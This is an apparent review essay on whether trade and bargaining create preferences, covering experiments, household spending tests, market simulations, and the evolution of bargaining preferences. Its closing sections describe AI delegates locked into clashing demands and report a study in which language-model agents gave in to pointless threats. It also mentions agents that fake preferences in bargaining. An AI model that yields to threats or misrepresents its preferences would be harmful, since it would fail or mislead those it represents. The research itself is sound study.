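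On this account, a market can create a preference in a modest sense. A person who ranked the ticket neither above nor below £4.30 before trading does rank it one way or the other afterwards, and which way depends on prices that gave them no information about the ticket.

Isoni and colleagues also consider a different account, in which people hate to sell for less than they expected to get. This dislike could be stable while the expected price changes. It would explain why high prices pulled valuations up more strongly than low prices pulled them down. The ranking of tickets against money shifts in both accounts, but if selling below the expected price counts as an outcome in itself, only the imprecise-preference account involves a new preference. Deciding between them would take an experiment that changes people's expectations after they have traded and tests whether their valuations move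 with those expectations.

Some evidence still supports Plott's view. In their 2007 experiment, Loomes and colleagues controlled for shaping and still found that the gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience. They found no such decline in preference reversal, in which people choose the safer of two bets and then put a higher price on the riskier one. Experience seems to remove some inconsistencies and leave others, and the prices people see along the way influence the values they settle on, much as early numbers influence language models.

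Sugden recounts that Daniel Kahneman objected to Plott's hypothesis on methodological grounds, comparing it to a science of vision that explains only illusions and takes accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue for distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. Similarly, someone who studies only how prices mislead people may miss that people also use prices to form sensible valuations.

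In a later email exchange with Sugden, Kahneman suggested that people can often tell which of their conflicting choices is more truly theirs. He had asked people whether they would replace a lost theatre ticket, and whether they would still buy a ticket after losing the same amount in cash. People asked about the lost ticket first often said they would not replace it, but then said they would buy a ticket after losing the cash. Those asked about the cash first said they would buy in both cases. Kahneman took this informal result to mean that people trusted their answer about cash more.

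One could do the same with Gimpel's students by showing them what they would have accepted for the elevator before and after the talks and asking which figure they stood by. Sugden doubts that people have a "true self" that gives consistent answers to such questions. If the students chose differently from one day to the next, there would be no fact about which preference the negotiation had changed.

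### What a couple's spending should look like

Laboratory negotiations last minutes or weeks, but couples negotiate for years, mostly out of sight, and leave a record of what they bought. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out what that record must look like if two people with fixed preferences share a budget and always reach efficient decisions. They made no assumption about how the couple decides. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, give a reason of principle for treating the couple as two people with their own preferences: economics is supposed to explain choices by individuals, and a household is not an individual.

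For a single consumer the theory makes a surprising prediction. Suppose the price of tea rises by £1, and the consumer receives just enough extra money to afford the old shopping basket. The resulting change in coffee purchases must equal the change in tea purchases when the price of coffee rises by £1 with the same kind of compensation. Economists write the effect of good *j*'s price on purchases of good *i* as

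*S*ᵢⱼ = ∂*q*ᵢ/∂*p*ⱼ + *q*ⱼ × ∂*q*ᵢ/∂*x*

where *q* stands for quantities, *p* for prices and *x* for total spending. The last term is the effect of the compensation. For one consumer with fixed preferences, *S*ᵢⱼ = *S*ⱼᵢ for every pair of goods, which is called Slutsky symmetry.

An efficient couple acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of two utilities,

*μ* × *u*₁ + (1 − *μ*) × *u*₂

This resembles the group utility in Harsanyi's theorem, except that the weight *μ*, which measures the first partner's influence, can change when prices or incomes do. Dearer rents, for example, might weaken the partner who could less afford to live alone. As long as *μ* stays put, the couple is indistinguishable from one consumer, and its responses to prices are symmetric. When a price change also moves *μ*, there is an extra effect:

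*S*ᵢⱼ = *σ*ᵢⱼ + *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ

Here *σ*ᵢⱼ is the symmetric part, *a*ᵢ is how much purchases of good *i* change when the first partner gains influence, and *b*ⱼ is how much influence that partner gains when good *j* becomes more expensive.

Suppose Ana likes tea and Ben likes coffee, and that if their influence stayed fixed, a £1 rise in the price of either drink would make them buy one more tin of the other. Each point of influence Ana gains adds 0.1 tins of tea and removes 0.1 tins of coffee. She gains 2 points when the price of tea rises by £1 and 1 point when the price of coffee does. The couple therefore buys 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 more tins of coffee when tea goes up, and 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 more tins of tea when coffee goes up. Because these numbers differ, a researcher who treated the couple as one person would conclude that its preferences were inconsistent or had changed.

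The theory still rules out some inconsistencies. With ten goods, 45 pairs could be asymmetric, and the same ten *a*s and ten *b*s have to account for all of them. This restriction makes the model testable, provided the data distinguish at least five goods.

In the model, a couple's spending can also depend on who earns the income. For one consumer, only total income matters, a property known as income pooling. In a couple, a pay rise for Ana may give her more influence and so shift spending towards tea, even if Ben's pay falls by the same amount. But all factors that affect purchases only through the partners' influence must change those purchases in the same proportions. If a change in Ana's share of income adds £6 to spending on tea and takes £3 from spending on coffee, then any other source of influence that adds £2 to spending on tea must take £1 from spending on coffee.

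Browning and Chiappori tested these predictions on a series of Canadian surveys of household spending. People who lived alone passed the symmetry test for a single consumer, but couples failed both that test and the test for income pooling. The data did not reject any of the weaker conditions for an efficient couple.

The comparison with people living alone makes this result more convincing. If couples had failed the symmetry test because of poor data or a badly chosen formula, people living alone should have failed it too. Living as a couple therefore seems to matter, and two fixed sets of preferences with a shifting balance of influence are enough to explain why couples fail the test.

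### The same test without formulas for demand

Browning and Chiappori had to assume a mathematical form for demand before they could estimate how purchases respond to prices. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007) developed a revealed preference test, which needs no such assumption because it checks a list of prices and purchases directly.

A consumer with fixed preferences will not buy basket A when B is cheaper and later buy B when A is cheaper, but a couple or larger group can. Perhaps Ana prefers A, Ben prefers B, and Ben had more say the second time. Two shopping trips can therefore never show that a couple is inconsistent.

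Three shopping trips can. Suppose a couple buys only tea, coffee and cocoa over three weeks. Each week a different drink costs £10 a tin and the other two cost £1. Oddly, the couple always buys four tins of the expensive one and one tin of each of the others, for £42. At the same week's prices, the baskets from the other two weeks would have cost £15 each, or £30 together.

If the couple's choice in the first week was efficient, at least one partner must have liked their share that week better than their share in either of the other weeks. Otherwise, each partner liked their share in some other week at least as much, and the couple could have bought both of those shares for no more than £30, leaving £12 to make both partners happier still. The same argument applies to the second and third weeks. But each partner can have only one favourite week, so with two partners and three weeks, the couple's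 choices cannot all have been efficient.

Two fixed preference rankings cannot explain such a couple's spending, even if the balance of power between the partners shifts. Either the couple wastes money, a third person has a say, or the partners' preferences changed. Someone who believes that preferences change should look for this kind of evidence, although only unusual purchases produce it.

### What it means when a couple passes

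If a couple passes these tests, the result gives no reason to think that either partner's preferences changed, but it doesn't show that they stayed the same.

The tests may be too easy to pass. Naidoo observes that many studies have failed to reject efficiency in families, but that hardly anyone has examined whether the tests could have detected inefficiency. When prices move together, as they often do, even an erratic household has few chances to make inconsistent choices.

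Better data would also not fix a gap in the logic. The equation above uses *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ to describe influence between Ana and Ben, but the algebra would be the same for one person whose taste moved back and forth between tea and coffee as their prices changed, which is roughly what the shaping hypothesis says prices do. Browning and Chiappori's results for people living alone are evidence against this as a general explanation, because shifting tastes should have appeared there too, but they do not rule out that tastes shift only around other people.

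Browning and Chiappori assume that some facts about a household, such as each member's share of its income, affect how it decides without affecting what its members like. Under their model, if spending on restaurants rises when Ana earns a larger share, that means she has gained influence. She may have, but she may instead have learned to enjoy restaurants from her new colleagues.

Suppose Ana comes to love coffee after ten years with Ben, and the couple's shopping shifts from tea to coffee. It would shift the same way if she still preferred tea but had given up arguing about it. The household's receipts can't show whether her preference changed, but what she orders when she travels alone might.

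## Market simulations in which goods acquire value through trade

In a simulated market, the programmer writes each trader's preferences into the code and can check them after any trade, whereas a couple's receipts can't show whether either partner's tastes changed. Simulations can therefore show how far traders can seem to develop new wants while every utility function stays the same.

### Traders that name prices at random

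In the late 1980s the economist Shyam Sunder taught a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, describes a market in which 12 traders, mostly his students, bought and sold an unnamed good. Each of the six sellers had a private cost for every unit, such as $34 for the first and $46 for the second, and each of the six buyers had private values. The market was a double auction, in which anyone could announce a price at any time and a sale occurred when a bid met an asking price. The students didn't know that supply and demand crossed at $82 to $86, but their prices soon settled in the low eighties.

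The students then wrote programs to trade for them, and wanted Sunder to enter one too. He and Dan Gode wrote a one-line strategy. A seller using it asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer offered a random price between zero and its value. The program had no memory and did not try to find the most profitable price. When 12 copies traded, prices varied more than the students' had, but still came close to the predicted range. The market captured about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, as the students' market had. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this. They published the result in 1993 and called the programs zero-intelligence traders.

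Ladley (2012) reports in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* that the result held across five patterns of supply and demand. Gode and Sunder also tested random traders that could bid at a loss. Prices in those markets did not converge, and more of the gains from trade were lost.

A small example shows why random bidding can waste so little of the possible gain from trade. A seller will not accept less than $60 for a bicycle, and two buyers value it at $100 and $70. A sale to the first buyer adds $40 in value, and a sale to the second adds $10. In each round, the seller asks a random price of at least $60, and each buyer bids a random price no higher than their own valuation. Rounds continue until the higher bid reaches the asking price, and that bidder gets the bicycle. The $70 buyer can win only in a round when the seller asks for $70 or less, so the $100 buyer gets the bicycle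 about 94 per cent of the time, and the average gain is about 96 per cent of the maximum. If everyone may name any price from zero to $200, including prices at which they would lose money, the buyers are equally likely to win and the average gain falls to 62.5 per cent.

Gode and Sunder described the limit on bids as a budget constraint that the market enforces, and concluded that efficiency comes largely from the rules of the auction. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market could enforce such a limit. An organiser can stop buyers from bidding more money than they have, but to stop them from bidding more than the good is worth to them, the organiser would have to discover each buyer's private value and confiscate any cash above it. The limit is a fact about the traders, who never make a deal that leaves them worse off. This objection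 seems right. In the bicycle example, the limit is the only difference between the two buyers, and removing it loses about a third of the gains. So random traders do have preferences. They rank a profitable deal above a loss, but not a large profit above a small one.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random traders' prices converge. The range of prices tends to narrow during a trading period, but it widens again when the next period starts. The median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. Cliff and Bruten found in *Zero is Not Enough* that random traders' average price can also be far from the equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric.

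People evidently trade differently from random traders, but the difference need not involve their tastes. Gjerstad and Shachat describe a program that uses past bids and sales to estimate how likely each price is to succeed, then chooses the price with the best expected profit. Its prices had a median standard deviation of 1.74, almost the same as people's. The program's values for the good are fixed, and only its estimates of what others will accept change. So when traders all come to pay about $84, it doesn't follow that any of them now values the good at $84.

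Random choices can also look like a preference. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that people who choose at random from what they can afford will still, on average, buy less of a good when its price rises. If shoppers each have £12 to spend on tea and coffee, and divide it all at random, they buy an average of six tins of each when both drinks cost £1 a tin. If tea goes up to £2, they buy an average of three tins of tea and six of coffee. Whatever the prices, they spend half their money on each drink on average, exactly like the imaginary consumer who stood in for the tea drinker and the coffee drinker. An economist who saw only the totals could conclude that the shoppers had a stable preference for variety, even though they had no preferences.

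Experimenters had found that a price ceiling can affect how people trade even when it is above the going price, and attributed this to people changing their strategies. Ladley reports that Gode and Sunder repeated the experiments with random traders, which have no strategy to change, and reproduced five of the seven known effects of such price controls.

### Why anyone would accept a good they cannot use

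Zero-intelligence traders buy only goods that already have a value in their code. In other simulations, agents learn to accept goods that give them no utility at all. Most of these build on Kiyotaki and Wright (1989), in *On Money as a Medium of Exchange*, who analysed an economy with three goods and three types of agent:

| Type of agent | Consumes | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Good 1 | Good 2 |
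| Type 2 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
| Type 3 | Good 3 | Good 1 |

In each period, every agent meets one other agent at random, and they can swap goods if both agree. An agent can store only one unit, and storing it reduces its payoff. When it consumes a unit, it immediately makes another unit of the good it produces. No two agents can satisfy each other directly. For example, a type 1 agent has what type 2 wants, but does not want what type 2 makes. Trade can therefore start only if an agent accepts a good it does not want to consume, in order to trade it later.

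Kiyotaki and Wright assumed that agents are fully rational and know what others will accept. They found that some goods become money, partly because of their physical properties and partly because of what agents believe about them.

Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990), in *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, asked whether agents could learn this by trial and error. Their agents did not know their utility function but could recognise utility when they experienced it. An agent gained 100 units of utility from eating the right good and nothing from eating any other. For each period of storage, it lost 0.1 units for good 1, 1 unit for good 2, and 20 units for good 3.

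Each type of agent had 72 rules for trading and 12 for eating. A trading rule might be to offer a swap when holding good 2 and meeting someone with good 1. Every rule had a score, called its strength, that started at zero. When several rules applied, the agent followed the strongest one, and that rule's strength then changed according to the results.

There were 50 agents of each type. After 1,000 periods, type 1 agents always held good 2 and type 3 agents always held good 1, which in each case was the good they produced. Type 2 agents held good 3 for 49.4 per cent of the time and good 1 for 50.6 per cent. They had learned to use good 1 as money, since they neither produce it nor get any utility from consuming it.

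### Following one trade

A type 2 agent has just eaten and now holds a unit of good 3, which costs 20 a period to store. Only type 3 agents want good 3, and they carry good 1. When the type 2 agent meets one of them, they swap. The type 3 agent eats the good 3, and the type 2 agent now holds a unit of good 1, which it does not want to eat. Later it meets a type 1 agent, which wants good 1 and is carrying good 2. They swap, the type 2 agent eats the good 2, and the cycle starts again.

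Each of these meetings has a chance of about one in three per period, so each stage lasts three periods on average, and type 2 agents spend about half their time holding good 1. Over a full cycle of six periods, the agent gains 100 from eating and loses about 60 from storing good 3 and 0.3 from storing good 1, for an average gain of about 6.6 a period. Type 1 agents will not take good 3, so an agent that refused good 1 would be stuck with good 3 and would lose 20 a period.

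Good 1 therefore has derived value for type 2 agents, like the amplifier that the bicycle buyer hunted for. In this simulation one can even trace where the value comes from, because the rules pay each other. The rule that makes an agent eat good 2 collects the utility. It pays part of its strength to the trading rule that obtained the good 2. That rule pays part of its own strength to the rule that kept good 1 uneaten in the previous period, which in turn pays the rule that accepted good 1. Marimon and colleagues list the strengths that these rules had reached for type 2 agents after 1,000 periods:

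| What the rule does (some also cover other situations) | Strength |
|---|---|
| Eats good 2 | 49.04 |
| Gives good 1 for good 2 | 4.86 |
| Keeps good 1 without eating it | 0.0089 |
| Gives good 3 for good 1 | 0.002 |

The strengths get smaller with each step away from the meal. A strength of 0.002 was still enough to make the agents accept good 1, because no stronger rule applied when an agent holding good 3 met one holding good 1.

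If type 1 agents stopped taking good 1, nothing would flow back along this chain, and the rules for accepting and keeping good 1 would slowly weaken. A rule's strength is a running average of its results, so one bad trade hardly affects a rule that agents have already used 10,000 times. For a while, type 2 agents would keep collecting good 1 although nobody wanted it, and an observer might mistake this slow learning for a new preference.

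Another complication is that good 1 also has the lowest storage cost. A type 2 agent with nobody to trade with would still be better off holding good 1 than good 3, saving 19.9 a period. The agent's utility function included that preference for low costs from the start.

The agents' eating habits also changed as they learned which good gave them utility. According to Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, the same thing happens to people in markets. The modellers built this process into the agents, so the agents' success is not evidence that it happens in people.

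### Learned habits that look like tastes

In another version, Marimon and colleagues changed what each type produces and set the storage costs at 1, 4 and 9. Type 3 agents now made good 2 and still wanted only good 3. After 500 periods they refused good 1 and held only good 2. After 1,000 periods they accepted good 1 and held it more than half the time. Their utility function hadn't changed, but good 1 had become useful for getting good 3 as the other agents' habits changed.

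QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a lecture that rebuilds these experiments in modern code, reports a similar final pattern, but the shift came within the first 50 periods. The timing seems to depend on small details of the program.

The agents developed a stranger habit when Marimon and colleagues raised the utility of the right good from 100 to 500, in an economy with the original production and storage costs. If agents are rational and patient, this change makes it worthwhile for type 1 agents to speculate by accepting good 3, despite its high storage cost, because they can soon exchange it for good 1. In theory, they would hold good 3 about 29 per cent of the time.

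The learning agents did accept good 3, about as often as they obtained good 1. But then they ate it, which gave them no utility. Judging by what they acquired and ate, they liked goods 1 and 3 about equally. In fact, their rules for eating were too general to tell the goods apart. QuantEcon's version produced a rule that amounted to eating whatever the agent was holding. It had a strength of only 0.17, compared with 333.70 for the rule for eating good 1, but it was still the strongest rule that applied to good 3. (In that version the agents usually avoided the problem by refusing good 3 in the first place.)

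The utility function gives eating good 3 a value of zero, yet the policy reliably eats it. The policy could be said to prefer eating good 3 to storing it, but it would be misleading to call this a taste created by trade, because the agent would eat any other unfamiliar good in the same way. Marimon and colleagues say this happened because the algorithm experimented too little. The agents rarely kept good 3 long enough to find out what they could trade it for.

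### Money that nobody can eat

The clearest case of value through trade is an object with no use. Marimon and colleagues added a "good 0" to their simulation, which gave no utility to anyone and cost nothing to store. They distributed 48 units at random among the 150 agents and, to keep the amount of money constant, let no one consume it. With storage costs of 9, 14 and 29 for the ordinary goods, the agents soon learned to accept good 0 in trade. After 1,250 periods, 46 per cent of type 1 agents, 28 per cent of type 2 agents and 21 per cent of type 3 agents held a unit.

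A variant with the original storage costs did not stabilize. Marimon and colleagues suspect that good 1, which cost only 0.1 to store, was too good a substitute for good 0. The value of good 0 therefore depended on the storage costs of the alternatives as well as on the agents' willingness to accept it from each other.

*Origin of Money* describes an agent-based model in which the good that becomes money depends on the agents' initial beliefs when the alternatives have identical properties, since costs then favor none of them. The agents learn from each other by an evolutionary process, and occasional random changes in strategy can cause the use of a particular money to collapse. Two populations with the same utilities may thus value different useless objects because their agents have different expectations about what others will accept. Roth and Schoumaker manipulated similar expectations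 in their bargaining experiment.

### When the modeller lets tastes change

In all these simulations the utility functions are fixed, so no amount of trading could have changed them. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell removed this restriction in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996), which describes a simulated world called Sugarscape. Its agents move around a grid gathering sugar and spice, and need both to survive. They differ in how much of each they need, but for an agent that needs the two equally,

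welfare = √(sugar × spice)

Such an agent is willing to give up, for one more unit of sugar, an amount of spice equal to the spice it holds divided by the sugar it holds. When these amounts differ between two neighbours, they exchange spice for sugar at the geometric mean of the two. They keep trading as long as each swap benefits both and does not reverse which of them values sugar more.

For example, suppose one agent has 5 units of sugar and 20 of spice, and its neighbour has 20 of sugar and 5 of spice. The first would give 4 units of spice for a unit of sugar, and the second would give a quarter of a unit. The geometric mean of these rates is √(4 × ¼) = 1, so they swap one for one. After seven swaps, the first agent has 12 units of sugar and 13 of spice, and would give only 13/12, or about 1.08, units of spice for another unit of sugar. That is almost three-quarters less than before.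 But its welfare formula has not changed, and it would give 4 units again if it returned to its original holdings.

In another version, tastes themselves can change. Each agent carries a string of cultural tags, which are simply zeros and ones. When neighbours meet, one of them may flip a tag to match the other's. The share of zeros, *f*, determines how much the agent cares about sugar. For an agent with equal needs, the formula becomes

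welfare = sugar^*f* × spice^(1 − *f*)

An agent with 12 units of each good and an *f* of 0.5 would give one unit of spice for one of sugar. If contact with sugar lovers raises its *f* to 0.6, it would give 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 units. This is a preference change in the strict sense, because the agent has the same holdings and no new information about either good.

Prices converged around a common level when tastes were fixed and agents did not die of old age. When tastes could change, prices kept shifting because the amounts that agents were willing to pay changed too.

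But tastes changed only because Epstein and Axtell wrote a rule that changed them, like the rule that moved the ideal points of Dharan and colleagues' bargainers. Trade did not cause the change even inside the simulation, because neighbours copied each other's tags whether or not they traded. Sugarscape therefore gives no evidence that trading changes tastes.

Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, makes a broader criticism of this tradition, which explains real-world patterns by producing similar ones in simulations. Modellers usually compare their overall results with the real pattern, but seldom have specific evidence for how their individual agents adapt. Many different rules might produce the same pattern. Shifting prices, for instance, could come from changing tastes, harvests or expectations.

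### Barter learned from rewards

Later simulations replaced hand-written rules with reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to earn more reward. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) placed such agents in a world where they could gather fruit, offer to swap it, and eat it. The reward for eating each kind of fruit was fixed. The agents learned to produce and barter fruit, and their prices responded to supply and demand in the directions textbooks predict.

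Prices also began to vary by location, and fruit was cheaper where it was abundant. Some agents learned to support themselves by buying fruit where it was cheap and carrying it to where it was expensive. Such an agent works to acquire fruit that it may never eat. As with good 1, the natural explanation is derived value, since the agent eventually trades the fruit for a better meal and its reward function never changed.

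Whether trade can create new preferences is less clear with reinforcement learning than with Sugarscape's trading formula. The reward is fixed, but training shapes the policy, and an agent that has spent a long time acquiring apples might keep choosing them when they no longer lead to reward. Detecting this would require a test in which the agent has nobody to trade with, because prices and trade routes can't reveal it.

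### What a simulation must hold fixed and record

A market simulation can test whether trade creates new preferences only if learning can change the agents' rankings of goods while the reward function and market rules stay the same. Preferences cannot change if the agents' utilities are fixed, and if a rule changes those utilities directly, the simulation's author has already decided the result. Simulations with trained policies meet this condition, as do markets of language-model agents. Nobody has written down the language-model agents' utilities, so researchers must measure their preferences before trading starts.

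Researchers should measure preferences with choices that offer no prospect of resale. Otherwise they will mistake a learned price for a learned taste, since an agent that expects to trade an apple for two bananas has good reason to choose the apple even if it prefers eating bananas. The agent should also have the same holdings each time, because a Sugarscape agent with plenty of sugar will give up less to get more. The goods have to have the same storage costs as well, or a preference for lower storage costs will look like a preference for the good itself.

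Researchers need to record refused offers as well as prices and completed sales. In the economy where type 3 agents began to accept good 1, the first sign would have been a change in which offers they refused. Researchers also need to know what each agent expects others to accept. In Marimon and colleagues' system, some of this is visible in the strengths of the rules. A neural network has no list of rules to inspect, so researchers would have to estimate the agent's expectations by varying its trading partners and observing how its offers change.

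Two comparisons would help to locate the cause of any shift. A group of agents that handle the same goods for the same length of time but never trade would show whether familiarity alone is enough. A market of random traders under the same rules would show which patterns can arise without learning or changed tastes. Gjerstad and Shachat's objection applies here too, because if the random traders' limits already contain the values that the researcher is trying to explain, those values will be wrongly attributed to the market.

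The hardest explanation to rule out is that agents keep choosing a good out of habit after it has stopped being useful. After a long period of trading, a researcher could take type 2 agents out of the market and repeatedly offer them a choice between good 1 and an unfamiliar object with the same storage cost. Neither gives any utility, but choosing the unfamiliar object earns a small reward. The agents might choose good 1 at first because it was useful in trade. With practice, an agent that valued it only for trade should switch. If an agent still chose good 1 after many rounds, neither the reward nor any prospect of exchange would explain its ranking. The researcher would first have to make sure that the agent had tried both options, because a learner that never samples the unfamiliar object can stay with good 1 without discovering the reward.

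## When success in bargaining selects or trains an agent's preferences

Success in bargaining can shape an agent's preferences, much as a trader can keep choosing a good it can no longer use because that choice was once rewarded. Evolution favors creatures that bargain well, employers appoint good negotiators, and developers train software to bargain better. The resulting agents may want things that were not part of anyone's original objective.

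### A taste for refusing bad offers

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but many people don't. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) cites an analysis of earlier experiments in which 43 per cent of proposers offered an even split, and responders rejected more than half of the offers below a quarter of the sum.

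In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari suggested how such a preference could arise. In their theory, called indirect evolution, people act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Preferences may spread genetically, or children may copy the values of successful parents and peers.

Suppose a proposer offers a responder a share of $100, in whole dollars, and both get nothing if the responder rejects it. One responder accepts any positive offer. Another resents low offers so much that she would rather both sides got nothing than take less than $40. If proposers care only about money and can tell the two apart, they offer $1 to the first and $40 to the second. The resentful responder earns $39 more than the other and never has to reject an offer. If people imitate those who earn more, resentment of low offers will become more common.

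She really would turn down $39, even from a stranger who could never tell anyone, so her resentment is not the kind of bluff that Rubinstein's model rules out. Refusing therefore has more than derived value to her. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) distinguishes two effects of such a preference on a player's payoff. The direct effect is the money she loses whenever she refuses an offer, and the indirect effect is the money she gains because proposers treat her differently. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) applies similar reasoning to retaliation. People who want to retaliate against those who harm them can do better than people who don't, even though retaliating cannot undo the damage.

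However, the responder's resentful preference must first appear through mutation or upbringing, and bargaining then determines how common it becomes. The preference is new to the population, but no individual has acquired one they previously lacked.

This process doesn't favour fairness either. A responder who would refuse anything below $99, and whom proposers could recognise, would get $99. Such preferences can prevent a deal when both sides have them. Even so, *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) cites a finding by Tore Ellingsen that preferences for aggressive bargaining can survive in Nash's demand game, where both parties make their demands at the same time. Results also change if people can choose whom they deal with. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), selfish people can lose out because they get stuck in wasteful arrangements with each other, but people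 who care about efficiency can lose out too.

### When nobody can see the preference

Suppose now that proposers cannot tell the two kinds of responder apart, so they make everyone the same offer. An offer of $40 always succeeds and leaves the proposer $60. An offer of $1 leaves the proposer $99, but only if the responder is the kind who accepts any offer. The low offer is better on average if more than 60/99 of responders, or about 61 per cent, are of that kind. In that case resentful responders get nothing, the others get $1, and resentment dies out. If the share is smaller, proposers offer everyone $40, including people who would have taken $1. Resentful responders therefore no longer have an advantage, because they never earn more than accepting ones.

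Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, showed for two-person games in general that a stable outcome has to be efficient if players can observe each other's preferences. If they can't, a stable outcome has to be an equilibrium of the game in which players care only about material payoffs.

When preferences are visible, agents can also gain by faking them. Someone who looks resentful but would accept any offer gets $40 from cautious proposers and still gets $1 from the rest. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* therefore models the abilities to detect and fake preferences as evolving along with the preferences.

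Huck and Oechssler found an exception in small groups. In their version of the game, a proposer can offer only an even split or the smallest possible amount. For example, in a group of 11, everyone splits $100 with everyone else, once in each role. Eight members accept any offer, and three are vengeful, meaning they reject low offers. Nobody knows who is vengeful, and so many members accept anything that everyone earns more by offering $1 than by offering $50.

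A vengeful member collects $99 from each of the eight accepting members, or $792, and rejects every offer. An accepting member collects $99 from each of the seven other accepting members, or $693, plus $1 from each of ten proposers, for a total of $703. The vengeful member earns $99 more as a proposer because it never bargains with itself and so faces one fewer vengeful member. In any group of fewer than 100 people, this exceeds what it loses by refusing $1 offers. As vengeful members multiply, proposers eventually switch to even splits because they fear rejection, not because they have become fairer.

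Some simulations have produced apparent fairness largely because of how they handled mutation. In a 2013 model by Rand and colleagues, each of 100 agents has a standard offer and a minimum that it will accept. Agents that earn more leave more copies, and a few copies mutate. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, note that the mutants got random values between 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Selection pulled the minimums towards zero, while mutation pushed them back up. When Akdeniz and van Veelen made each mutation a small step up or down instead, offers and minimums generally fell. As with the bargainers whose ideals Dharan and colleagues programmed to shift, much of the result came from a rule the modellers chose.

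Both versions also predict that a minimum of zero is the most common and that higher minimums are steadily rarer. People in experiments do not show this pattern. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that a good explanation must include some way for refusal to benefit the responder, such as proposers learning how little each responder will accept.

### Giving a delegate different preferences

Someone who would settle for $1 can send a representative who would refuse less than $40. Economists call this strategic delegation, and like indirect evolution, it works only if the other side knows what the representative wants. It can go badly wrong if both sides try it. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk (*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*), two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If neither can check what the other has done until it is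 too late, they are stuck with demands that add up to 120 per cent.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, looked for changes to delegates' preferences that would benefit both sides. In their main example, two countries want the same desert because it contains oil. Each lets a commission decide whether to demand the desert, and each commission will send an army to back up its decision. The payoffs to countries A and B are:

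| | B demands | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| A holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both sides make demands, they go to war. If the countries sent their leaders without armies, two demands would be harmless and each country would get 1. But neither commission would choose this, because having an army is better whatever the other side does.

The countries therefore agree to change both commissions' instructions. The commissions must leave the armies at home, but must treat two competing demands as if they were still worth −3. The commissions still face the same table, so they should make the same choices, but competing demands no longer lead to war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves both countries at least as well off however their commissions would have played. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time,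 for instance, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

The commissions now treat a harmless clash as a disaster, though neither country believes it is one. The countries wrote this preference into the instructions beforehand to influence the bargaining, so the bargaining did not produce it. It may not be a full preference either. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the countries could pay their commissions according to the new numbers, in which case the members would dislike a clash only because it would cost them money.

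### Deflecting threats with a surrogate goal

A related proposal, surrogate goals, aims to make threats less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld came up with the idea in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal by making it care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as it does about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

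Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about burnt money. She also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if both work equally well, so Bob might make his agent slightly less likely to give in to the harmful one.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to build such agents from language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a threat to burn money that would cost the same to carry out. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory and threatens either to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount.

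In the team's early tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, which shows how easily an agent's reaction to a threat can be misread. Someone who saw only that a model gave up a campaign so that someone else wouldn't bake $100 worth of pineapple pizzas might infer that the model intensely disliked pineapple pizza. The team had to instruct the models to ignore pointless threats before it could test anything else.

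Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5, by then an old model, worked much better, and so did a method with three prompts. The first prompt is for the model to check whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the second is for the model to rewrite it as an ordinary threat. The third, which doesn't mention burnt money or surrogate goals, is for the model to respond to the rewritten version.

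With this method, the system reacts as if it cared about burnt money, but the final decision comes from a model that is given only a threat to spread rumours. When there is no threat, the system seems to give little weight to burnt money. This is what Bob wants, since he would not want his agent to spend his funds campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The team tested for this kind of side effect with 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could save money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The three-prompt method did best across these and other tests of side effects, while fine-tuning and simple instructions had strong unwanted effects in some tests.

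Delegates can get similar benefits without any new goal. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that renegotiate. They compute what they would have done by default and, if the result would be wasteful, switch to an outcome that is better for both sides.

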